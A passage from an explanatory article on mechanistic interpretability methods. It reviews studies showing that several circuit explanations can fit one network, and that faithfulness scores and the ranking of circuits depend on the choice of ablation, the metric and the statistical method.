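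| A, B | h1 | h2 | h3 | g1 | g2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each description can now serve as an explanation of the network, and each predicts the result of an interchange intervention correctly.

| | "A without B, or B without A" | "At least one, but not both" |
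|---|---|---|
| Where the steps are | h1 and h2 | g1 and g2 |
| Example of a swap | Run on 1, 1 with h1 from 1, 0 | Run on 0, 0 with g1 from 1, 1 |
| Predicted output | 1 | 1 |
| Network's output | 1 | 1 |

In the first swap, turning on h1 also switches off g2, so the output comes on. All the other swaps match too, and both explanations have an IIA of 100%, even when we swap both variables together.

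These two explanations are incompatible under the study's definition because they name different algorithms, but they describe two stages of one computation, and a fuller explanation could include both. Some of the rival explanations in the study's counts may fit together in the same way. The counts are therefore better evidence that the tests fail to single out one explanation than that the explanations contradict one another.

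### Larger networks, longer training and simpler tasks

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the problem persisted when the researchers made the tiny network larger, trained it for longer, added noise during training or trained it on several tasks at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that the number of valid explanations in these experiments grew dramatically with network size. In a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits.

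The follow-up study *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* looked for conditions under which uniqueness returns. It again trained small networks on logic tasks, but varied their design and training. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that push a network to use fewer connections were only weakly associated with uniqueness, though they might be expected to leave only one circuit.

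Task difficulty strongly predicted the number of explanations. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway, but the number of redundant circuits increased. Both can happen because one pathway can belong to many circuits, each with different extra connections that make no difference to the output. A researcher looking for the route from input to output might then find only one, while a researcher counting circuits would still find many.

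### Breaking ties with a second test

Explanations that score equally on one metric may still differ in ways the metric does not measure. Suppose another XOR network has two hidden units, u and v. The first unit, u, equals A + B, and the second, v, is 1 when both inputs are true and 0 otherwise. The output is u − 2v, and anything above 0.5 counts as "true".

One interpretation is that u means "at least one" whenever it is 1 or more, v means "both", and the output is true if the first holds and the second doesn't. A rival interpretation is that u means "true" only when it is exactly 1, so u already stores the answer and the output copies it. Both interpretations agree with the activations at every step on all four inputs.

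An interchange intervention distinguishes the two interpretations. If we run the network on (0, 0) and replace u with its value from (1, 1), then u is 2, v is 0 and the output is 2, which counts as "true". The first interpretation predicts this, but the rival predicts "false" because u is not exactly 1.

"Which Circuit is it?", a series of blog posts, tried several tests in turn on a similar XOR network. Tests that used only inputs and outputs could not distinguish the two leading circuits, numbered 34 and 44. The third post, *poking and editing the circuits*, reports that both behaved like the whole network under noise and on inputs far outside the normal range. When the network was instead trained without noise, the best circuit depended on the test, with one leading circuit more robust to noise and another better on unusual inputs.

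The researchers then changed individual units in the whole network and made the same changes in the circuits. When they used values that the units normally take, circuit 34 predicted the network's response slightly better than circuit 44. More extreme values were less helpful for telling the candidates apart. When the researchers set units inside the circuits to these values, almost every candidate passed, probably because the units had reached the limit of their range. Every candidate failed when the researchers set units outside the circuits to extreme values.

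The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, describes experiments that swap either an entire circuit or everything outside it between runs on different inputs. Several circuits had perfect scores when the researchers swapped the circuit itself. Circuit 34 was clearly ahead only when they swapped everything outside the circuit. Even then, several versions of circuit 34 with the same units but different connections had identical scores, so the series provides a basis for choosing between sets of units but not between sets of connections.

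In their paper on dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues explain such results by treating a test as a collection of questions about the network. A question might be what the output will be after a particular swap. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer of e to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one of the admissible explanations has the lowest error. IIA fits this scheme as 1 − L, with interchange interventions as the questions.

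Requiring explanations to answer more questions correctly can reduce the number that pass, but can't increase it. Researchers can also restrict which explanations they admit, for example to only the simplest ones, but more than one may still pass. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a network with two mirror-image pathways. A circuit with just one pathway is as simple as a circuit with just the other, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either.

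Interventions on single components do settle that case, just as a swap revealed the flaw in the explanation that mentioned only one of two copies of i + j. Interchange interventions therefore distinguish more explanations than circuit faithfulness does, but more than one explanation can still pass, as the two perfect explanations of XOR show.

### How far the counts carry over to language models

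Because the researchers tried every candidate, the rival explanations that passed can't be the result of a poor search method. But we can't infer from these counts how often rival explanations pass in large networks, where we can expect size to have opposing effects. A language model has vastly more components, which allows more rival explanations. It also has many more possible inputs and outputs than an XOR network, which can make a test much harder to pass by accident.

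*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect ties in language models. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a network's size that some with few connections in common must produce nearly the same final vector. If the network scores its top answer far enough above the others, the small difference between these vectors doesn't change the prediction. The theorem proves that such circuits exist under its assumptions, but not that researchers are likely to find them.

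Exhaustive tests on parts of language models have had mixed results. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that controls the answer in the IOI task. A set passed if swapping in its activations from another sentence made the model give that sentence's answer often enough. They tested all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting point. Exactly one pair passed in each of the five models, but none passed in GPT-2 small, which needed three heads.

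The smallest explanation can therefore be unique in a language model, at least for one task and one kind of intervention. But the result depends on the pass mark. When He and colleagues raised it to a success rate of 95%, some of the five models needed three heads instead of two. A unique smallest set also doesn't rule out larger sets that pass but omit one of its heads.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found ties more often. The experiments used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This often made the model favour "Simba" over "Scar".

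Yavuz tested all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of the 12 selected neurons. Among the questions where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. The test covered only these 12 neurons, so there may be further alternatives involving others.

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the original logit difference was below 4, but for 4 of the 13 where it was 4 or more. Yavuz calls this exploratory because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after seeing some of the results.

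The neurons' effects roughly add up, which may explain some of the pattern. Suppose each neuron lowers the logit difference by 0.5. Four neurons only cancel a difference of 2, so overturning it takes five, and a group of 12 has room for two separate sets of five. Overturning a difference of 5 takes 11 neurons, and any two sets of 11 from that group must overlap. A tie can therefore occur because the answer was easy to change, even if no mechanism has a dedicated backup.

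Researchers also disagree about how much rival circuits in language models differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports circuits with different structures that carry out the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its rival circuits are not functionally interchangeable. Choosing the wrong circuit mainly means locating the mechanism in the wrong place if the rivals are interchangeable, but if they aren't, it can also lead to wrong predictions about what the network will do.

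## Rescoring published circuits in language models

Researchers who publish a circuit usually report one score from one version of the test. Miller and colleagues retested three circuits that others had found in language models, changing only the test settings. The scores changed enough to affect how much we should trust the circuits.

### The IOI circuit under other settings

Wang and colleagues got their 87% by mean-ablating nodes at specified token positions. Miller and colleagues varied both the test and the calculation.

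| Change | Effect on the share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over a larger reference set | Higher |
| Test only sentences that mention the repeated name first | Higher than with the other order |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Substantially higher |

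The difference between mean and resample ablation was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit by its connections and positions, so ablating edges at the specified positions comes closest to testing their claim. The median score in that test was well over 100%, which Miller and colleagues find concerning. They think Wang and colleagues might have chosen different edges if they had seen such scores.

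The size of the reference set probably matters because an average over few sentences retains some of what is particular to each. Wang and colleagues used about seven sentences per template, so each sentence contributed about a seventh of the average.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 26 heads on new sentences and corrected for the score of the fully ablated network. The circuit recovered 95.6% with mean ablation, 64.4% with resample ablation, and 90.6% with optimal ablation, which uses constants trained to keep the circuit's output close to the network's. With a pass mark of 85%, the circuit would fail only under resample ablation.

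### What an average hides

The order of averaging and dividing, which made the difference between 80% and 125% in an earlier example, matters most when the network gives the two names nearly equal logits on some sentences. In the IOI data, some sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. If the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 0.01 in the full network and by 2 in the circuit, the circuit recovers 20,000%, even though neither difference is enormous. One such sentence among a hundred ordinary ones would triple the average percentage, so it is safer to average first and then divide.

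Even among the middle half of the sentences, scores spanned up to about 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual sentences. They suggest that researchers report the worst cases as well as the average.

### Two more circuits

The second circuit comes from a four-layer attention-only transformer. It completes a docstring, the written description of a Python function, by naming the function's next argument. The original researchers used resample ablation on nodes and counted how often the circuit named the right argument. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit did much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. If the original researchers had ablated edges, they might therefore have trusted their circuit more or less than they did, depending on whether they used mean or resample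 ablation.

The docstring circuit also scored poorly when its components were restricted to the positions specified in its description. The components are apparently also needed at other positions in the text.

The third circuit recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. With everything mean-ablated, the model is right about a third of the time, as if guessing. With everything resample-ablated, it is never right, because the replacement activations come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and so supply a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation, where it has to overcome that wrong answer as well as supply the right one. Miller and colleagues add that the low score doesn't refute the original researchers, who wanted to find where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found the full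 circuit.

### Two metrics for two goals

Researchers often score automatic search methods by how much the circuits they find overlap with a published circuit. As the compiled transformer showed, a method can score lower only because it uses a different ablation from the one used to define the published circuit.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixes more of the test in advance. It supplies the altered input for every test example and scores each search method by how faithful its circuits are at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. This scoring rewards methods that find small, faithful circuits, and no one has to choose a single circuit size for the comparison.

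They also noticed that researchers use the word "faithfulness" for two goals. Some want to find the components that help a model do a task. Others want every component that affects the answer, including those that make it worse. Some studies search for circuits with one goal and score them by the other.

The benchmark therefore has two metrics. Let f(k) be the corrected faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share k of the edges, so that f is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for one that matches the network. Then

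integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) = area under the curve f(k),

integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) = area between the curve f(k) and the line at 1.

A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. The following invented example compares two search methods on both metrics, using only three circuit sizes and the area between 10% and 100%.

| Method | f at 10% of edges | f at 50% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
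|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.07 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Method A scores better on CPR because its circuits do the task better than the network does, while Method B scores better on CMD because its circuits match the network more closely. In GPT-2 small, a search could produce results like A's by omitting the heads that lower the correct name's score. The omission matters if the goal is to explain everything that influences the model's choice, rather than just how it finds the right name.

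Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the best and worst possible values of CPR and CMD are hard to know for a real network, so they added a model trained to perform IOI with a known circuit. In that model, they can count how many edges a method gets right.

### Reproducing a model's mistakes

A circuit can match the network's average logit difference and still answer differently when the network is wrong. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of the 100,000 IOI sentences that Zhang and colleagues generated. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore agree with the network 99.1% of the time but reproduce none of its mistakes.

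To detect this, Zhang and colleagues calculated agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers. They tested the circuit of Wang and colleagues and three circuits found by automatic methods: ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so barely changes the output. EAP-IG estimates the effect of each edge from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep. All three methods selected edges to match the model's full output, including its mistakes. The results below are for mean ablation.

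| Circuit | Size | Logit difference recovered | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 95.6% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 116.7% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 98.7% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 148.6% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the mistakes. The circuits reproduce fewer because they strongly favour the right name. Under resample ablation, the Edge Pruning circuits reproduced only 17.6% of the mistakes, even though they recovered 100.2% of the average logit difference.

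A smaller gap between the last two columns isn't always an improvement. Under resample ablation, the circuit of Wang and colleagues reproduced a larger share of the model's mistakes, 40.6%, but a smaller share of its right answers, 91.2%. For the docstring circuit, the gap shrank from 41 to 8 percentage points, mainly because the circuit reproduced far fewer of the right answers.

A shortage of mistakes for the search to learn from can't fully explain why circuits reproduce a smaller share of a model's wrong answers than of its right ones. On a set of difficult school science questions, Gemma-2 2B was wrong in 38% of the examples used for the search. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges still reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

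Another possibility is that mistakes are mostly close calls, which any small difference between circuit and model can reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing wrong answers with right answers that the model had given by an equally narrow margin. For one circuit in Llama-3.1 8B, this matching lowered agreement on right answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for wrong answers, so close calls fully explain that circuit's gap. But in IOI, the gap persisted for every circuit and every kind of ablation in the main comparison.

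Zhang and colleagues also recovered most of the mistakes by extending the circuit of Wang and colleagues. They searched 3,574 combinations of heads and positions outside the circuit and added 63 of them. On 26,000 new sentences, which included 225 mistakes, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the mistakes, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes. Shifting the original circuit's scores towards the wrong name, until it lost as many right answers as the extended circuit, reproduced only 20.4%.

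With the extension, the circuit matched 137 more of the model's mistakes but 106 fewer of its right answers. These changes largely cancel out in a single agreement score, which rose by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Some of the added heads carry information about the object. Zhang and colleagues changed what these heads read from the object's position, for example from "bone" to "snack", without changing the rest of the sentence. This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they also held the S-inhibition heads at their earlier values, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so part of the influence passes through heads that were already in the circuit. GPT-2 small's choice between the two names therefore depends partly on the object being given, which plays no role in the simple algorithm for IOI. It is unclear which property of the object matters.

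Whether this counts against the original circuit depends on the goal. The circuit may still be a good explanation of how the model gets the answer right, which is the goal CPR measures. But it leaves out most of what causes the model's errors, so it would be poor for diagnosing them. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing the model's mistakes as necessary, but not sufficient, for a circuit to explain the model's behaviour.

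### Circuits in networks with few connections

Another way to get more trustworthy circuits is to train a network that is easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

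The circuit for each of 20 simple tasks was the smallest one found with a loss of at most 0.15, which roughly corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of 86%. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. The circuit that closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Gao and colleagues checked their circuits by mean ablation. Ablating everything outside a circuit preserved performance, and ablating the circuit itself severely damaged it. They averaged activations over the general training data, whereas Wang and colleagues had averaged over sentences built from the same templates as the test sentences. A general average preserves less information about the task, so the circuit has to supply more of the answer. But they searched for circuits that performed well, so a circuit may not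 fail where the network fails.

Gao and colleagues have some evidence about failures from a circuit that determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign that the list is nested inside another. If this is right, a long list should dilute the signal and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets. The intact network made this mistake. Adding unmatched opening brackets in a comment caused it to use too many brackets. These tests changed only the input, so they don't depend on the choice of ablation.

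They still say that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and that full confidence would require "some variant of causal scrubbing", which would also test the role the explanation gives to each node.

### Which published circuits pass statistical tests

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing how other circuits would score. Shi and colleagues compared six circuits with idealised standards and with random circuits. Two were in compiled transformers, where the correct circuit is known. The other four were the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit, and the circuits for the greater-than and induction tasks. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. In the induction task, a small transformer repeats a sequence from earlier in the text.

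They applied three strict tests, two of which were the equivalence and minimality tests described earlier. The third, an independence test, removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are statistically unrelated to the whole network's scores.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
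| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring circuit's minimality result is unclear. The main results list it as a pass, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges stood out from random ones.

None of the four circuits from trained networks came close to passing the equivalence test. To pass, a circuit should outscore the network on roughly 40% to 60% of inputs. The IOI circuit did so on 24%, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%.

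The passes also need caution, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data show no clear difference, and the sample may be too small to show one. If a circuit outscored the network on 3 of 10 inputs, it would pass the equivalence test, because chance could easily produce that result. If it did so on 300 of 1,000, it would fail. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real differences. The induction circuit's results are also hard to compare with the others because they rest on zero ablation, while the tests of the other circuits from trained networks replaced activations with ones from altered inputs.

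The greater-than and IOI circuits both failed the minimality test. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

Their more lenient tests compare each circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, and the docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits 30% as large as their models. This rules out luck, but beating a large random circuit is easier than it sounds, because even a very large one will usually lack something essential. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 90%, the chance that it includes all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

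When circuits were removed in the IOI and greater-than tasks, replacing only the circuit did more damage than replacing every component in the model. This can happen if the leftover components push the model towards a wrong answer, while the output of a fully replaced model favors no answer. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

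### How certain a measured score is

Every score is estimated from a limited number of inputs and interventions, so a difference between two circuits' scores may be due to chance. Researchers can report a confidence interval, but the usual kind assumes that they chose the number of runs beforehand. In practice, they often check the results after a few hundred runs and decide whether to continue, and each check gives them another chance to stop when random variation happens to favor one circuit.

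Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes intervals that remain valid however often someone looks. The simplest version starts from a standard bound. For scores between 0 and 1 and a number of runs n fixed beforehand, the true average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the measured one with a probability of at least 1 − δ. To allow for repeated looks, Asiaee replaces δ with the much smaller value 6δ/(π²n²). These values add up to δ over all possible n, so the total risk of ever being wrong stays below δ. The price is a wider interval. After 2,000 runs with δ = 0.05, the margin grows from 3 to 7 percentage points.

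A second version narrows the interval by imagining a gambler for each possible value m of the true average. The gambler bets on whether the next score will be above or below m, at odds that would be fair if m were correct. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is at most 5%, so if the gambler does it, Asiaee excludes m from the interval. When scores vary little from run to run, gamblers quickly make money betting against wrong values, and the interval shrinks.

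Asiaee applied both versions to IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the logit difference restored by putting the circuit's normal activations into a run on an altered sentence. All the circuits scored between 95.9% and 97.2%. After 2,000 runs, the margin was about 7 percentage points with the simple version and about 0.5 with the betting version. Showing that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% took 1,875 runs with the simple version and 102 with the betting version.

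These percentages are not comparable with the 87% from Wang and colleagues, because restoring a late head also restores the information it received from earlier heads. That helps explain how just three name mover heads could recover 96.4%. Asiaee also caps recovery at 100%, because the method requires scores within a fixed range. A circuit that exceeded the network's logit difference on every sentence would therefore get a perfect score.

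The same paper describes a way to look for failures without distorting the average. Researchers can sample suspicious interventions more often and give each one less weight. If one kind of swap should make up 1% of the test but makes up 10% of the sample, each such swap gets a tenth of the normal weight. In an experiment with an accurate explanation, this method roughly doubled the number of runs needed to confirm a high score, so it is more useful for finding failures than for certifying success.

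More runs cannot settle which interventions to sample. Asiaee shows this with a network that recognises handwritten digits and has 512 units in its second hidden layer. Simplified versions kept 256 of these units or combinations of them. In each test, every retained unit had a fixed probability of taking its value from another image, and the score was how often the original and simplified networks gave the same answer.

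| How the network was simplified | Agreement when each unit has a 10% chance of a swap | Agreement when the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units whose values vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units with learned formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

Even with the simple intervals, the margin of error in the last column is 4.6 percentage points, far less than the drop of 30 or more points from one column to the next. In a separate comparison, three output metrics gave similar results when the probability of a swap was 20% or less. But at 50%, one version of the same test gave 67.4% when it counted matching answers and 57.8% when it used a capped KL divergence, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

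## When the intervention itself changes the verdict

When about half of the units in Asiaee's digit network take their values from other images, the network is probably in a state that no single image would produce. The sharp drop in agreement may therefore partly reflect how the network behaves in such states rather than how it recognises digits.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that these states are hard to avoid. Suppose a layer has two units whose values for one class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). If we run the network on the second input but copy the first unit's value from the first input, we get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. The paper proves that, with enough swaps, the same happens for every shape except a box with sides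 parallel to the axes, because only in such a box can each unit take any of its values regardless of the other unit's value.

The same paper measured the effect for three common interventions, including Boundless DAS. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from one another. Researchers therefore can't assume they are observing the network in a normal state, though this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

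### How a replaced signal can reverse a ranking

When researchers ablate everything outside a circuit, the heads inside it still compute their own values, but some of their inputs are artificial. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two signals, 3g and 2, where g comes from elsewhere in the network and always equals 1 in ordinary use. Circuit A produces the first signal and circuit B the second, so A is responsible for the network's usual output of 3. But if a researcher sets g to zero, A outputs 0 while B still outputs 2, so B looks more faithful because its output is closer to 3.

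In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this change in a circuit's surroundings "context distortion". They investigated whether faithfulness scores can lead researchers to choose the worse of two circuits, and whether context distortion is the cause.

They used 14 tasks. Four involve trained language models with published circuits: IOI, greater-than, docstring completion and completing acronyms. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. For every circuit, they took two measurements:

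- Faithfulness is the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the intact network on 100 prompts, where a lower divergence is better. They measured it under resample, mean and zero ablation.
- Answer agreement is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact network, right or wrong, on 100 other prompts. They always measured it under resample ablation, with replacement activations from three other prompts in turn. For greater-than, they instead counted how often the circuit named a later year.

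A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score has the lower answer agreement. Geng and colleagues compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit would keep more of the network's behaviour.

### Misranking without any search

Geng and colleagues first made circuits without a search, to rule out a poor search method as the cause. They took each published or known circuit, removed some of its components and added the same number from outside it. The edits ranged from one component to 75% of the circuit. For IOI, this gave 180 edited circuits, or 16,110 pairs.

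Under resample ablation, faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of these pairs in the four language-model tasks. On the greater-than task, the rate was 4.4% with resample ablation and 6.2% with mean ablation. With zero ablation it was 53.4%, while a coin toss would have misranked at most 50%. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the circuit with the better faithfulness score gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the other.

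Zero ablation is sometimes more reliable than mean ablation. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions of it, faithfulness misranked 33.9% of the pairs under mean ablation but only 3.9% under zero ablation. Heavier edits sometimes caused fewer errors. Under mean ablation, 25 of the 30 comparisons were wrong when edits had replaced 5% of the IOI circuit, but none were wrong when edits had replaced half of it. This may be because a badly damaged circuit is easy to recognise.

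Zero ablation can misrank circuits even in a model built to contain a known circuit. In one InterpBench model, it ranked the known circuit and an edited version in the wrong order in 129 of 180 comparisons. In those 129, the circuit with the better score reproduced the network's answers less often than the other circuit, by an average of 61 percentage points.

### Misranking among discovered circuits

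Geng and colleagues then ran four automatic search methods 30 times on each task and trimmed all 1,680 circuits to the size of the task's published or known circuit. The methods were ACDC, EAP-IG, the simpler gradient method EAP, and Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep. The table gives the share of circuit pairs that faithfulness misranked in the four language-model tasks. Both circuits in each pair come from the same method and task.

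| Method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

In the InterpBench models, the rates under resample ablation were lower, from 2.5% to 16.2%.

Misranking rates are higher for discovered circuits than for edited ones, but the errors are usually smaller. Search methods tend to return circuits of similar quality, which are harder to put in order. Among the misranked pairs in the language-model tasks under resample ablation, the median difference in answer agreement was 0.67 percentage points, or 2 answers out of 300 for most of these tasks. The difference reached 5 points in only 36 of 959 misranked pairs. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for these counts, so another 100 prompts might well have reversed some of the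 pairs. Zero ablation again led to larger errors, with a difference of at least 5 points in 506 of 2,192 pairs.

### Whether answer agreement is a fair standard

A misranked pair shows that two measurements disagree, but the error isn't always clearly in the faithfulness score. KL divergence compares whole distributions, while answer agreement counts only the top answer. Suppose the intact network gives "Mary" a probability of 52% and "John" 48%. One circuit gives 49% and 51%, and another gives 95% and 5%. The first circuit's KL divergence is only 0.002, but its top answer is wrong. The second gets the top answer right with a KL divergence of 0.77. Geng and colleagues would call the second circuit better, but the first is much closer to the intact network's probabilities.

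Other faithfulness metrics misranked pairs of circuits about as often as KL divergence did. In the language-model tasks, across all four methods under resample ablation, the error rate was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference. In 1,354 of the 15,948 comparisons across all three kinds of ablation, all three metrics gave the better score to the circuit with lower answer agreement. But logit difference and probability difference don't measure quite the same thing as answer agreement either, since they give better scores for right answers even where the intact network is wrong.

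The standard also depends on resample ablation, which distorts the context too. When faithfulness is also measured with resample ablation, both measurements come from circuits in the same kind of artificial context, so the distortion doesn't obviously explain why they disagree. The difference between distributions and answers, or between two samples of prompts, might be enough to explain it. When faithfulness is measured with zero ablation, the rise from 4.4% to 53.4% shows that changing the replacement value can reorder the circuits, but it doesn't by itself show which order is right. Miller and colleagues found that each type of ablation tests the circuit on a somewhat different task, and a standard based on zero ablation might have made resample ablation look unreliable.

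The known circuits offer some independent support for the standard. In the ten InterpBench models, they matched the intact network on at least 97.3% of answers, and agreement generally fell as edits replaced more of the circuit. The docstring task offers weaker support, since its published circuit matched on only 34%. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the network's answers without containing the real mechanism, so they claim only that faithfulness misranks behaviour.

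### Restoring the normal signals

If context distortion causes a misranking, undoing part of the distortion should correct the order. Geng and colleagues tested this on 100 misranked pairs of circuits. At some connections outside a circuit, they replaced the artificial signal with the one the intact network produces on the same prompt. They left the circuits, the other replacements and the KL calculation unchanged. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections whose restoration gave the better score to the circuit with the higher original answer agreement. They counted a pair only if the correction held on both the prompts used for the search and new ones.

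When the ablated connections were grouped by the component they feed into, restoring only about 5% of the groups was enough in 60 cases. A typical success at this level restored 17 connections into a single component. Of the successes, 49 were among the 50 cases that originally used resample ablation, so activations from real prompts can also distort the context.

Unlike the misranking rates, these results show that the order in these cases depended on the signals that the ablation had replaced. The formula for KL divergence was the same before and after, so it can't explain the change in order.

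The result is weaker evidence that context distortion explains misranking in general. Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 restorations per case and counted a case as a success if any of them worked. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of reversing the order, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. Checking on new prompts guards against prompt-specific flukes, but almost any change of context might still reorder two circuits with similar scores. They ran no matched random controls. It would also help to know how often the same procedure reverses a correct ranking. If it did so just as often, the test would show only that rankings are fragile.

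The choice of cases limits the result further. Geng and colleagues included only pairs that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts and that differed by at least 0.5 points in answer agreement. They also balanced the cases across tasks, search methods and types of ablation. The 96% therefore applies only to these 100 cases, and it remains unknown what share of all misrankings context distortion causes. Restoration also would not make a better faithfulness score, because a restored signal may supply information that the circuit would not compute on its own.

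For future work, they suggest stating which outside signals a circuit depends on and testing whether the sources of those signals belong in it. In the example with g, a circuit that included the source of g would have kept its output of 3.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* treats the harm from an unnatural state as dependent on the claim a researcher wants to support. The state may do no harm if what is unnatural about it doesn't affect the rest of the network. For example, if later layers use only the sum of two units, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other leaves the output unchanged. The change would still mislead someone who wanted to know what the first unit contributes on its own.

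The paper also gives an example of an intervention that works for the wrong reason. A small network has three hidden units and chooses class A if their sum is above zero. Each class has two typical inputs. To make the network classify a B input as A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes to the input's activations in the previous layer.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
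|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both altered inputs as A, but the first B input changes class only because of unit 3, which is off for every ordinary input. We therefore can't use this result to learn how the network normally recognises A, even though the intervention seems to confirm that the researcher has found what distinguishes the classes.

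An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a separate signal can change the answer to a third class, C. A signal of 0.8 is normally too weak to do this, but it is strong enough once the intervention has switched on unit 3. A researcher who tested the intervention only with weaker signals would miss this effect.

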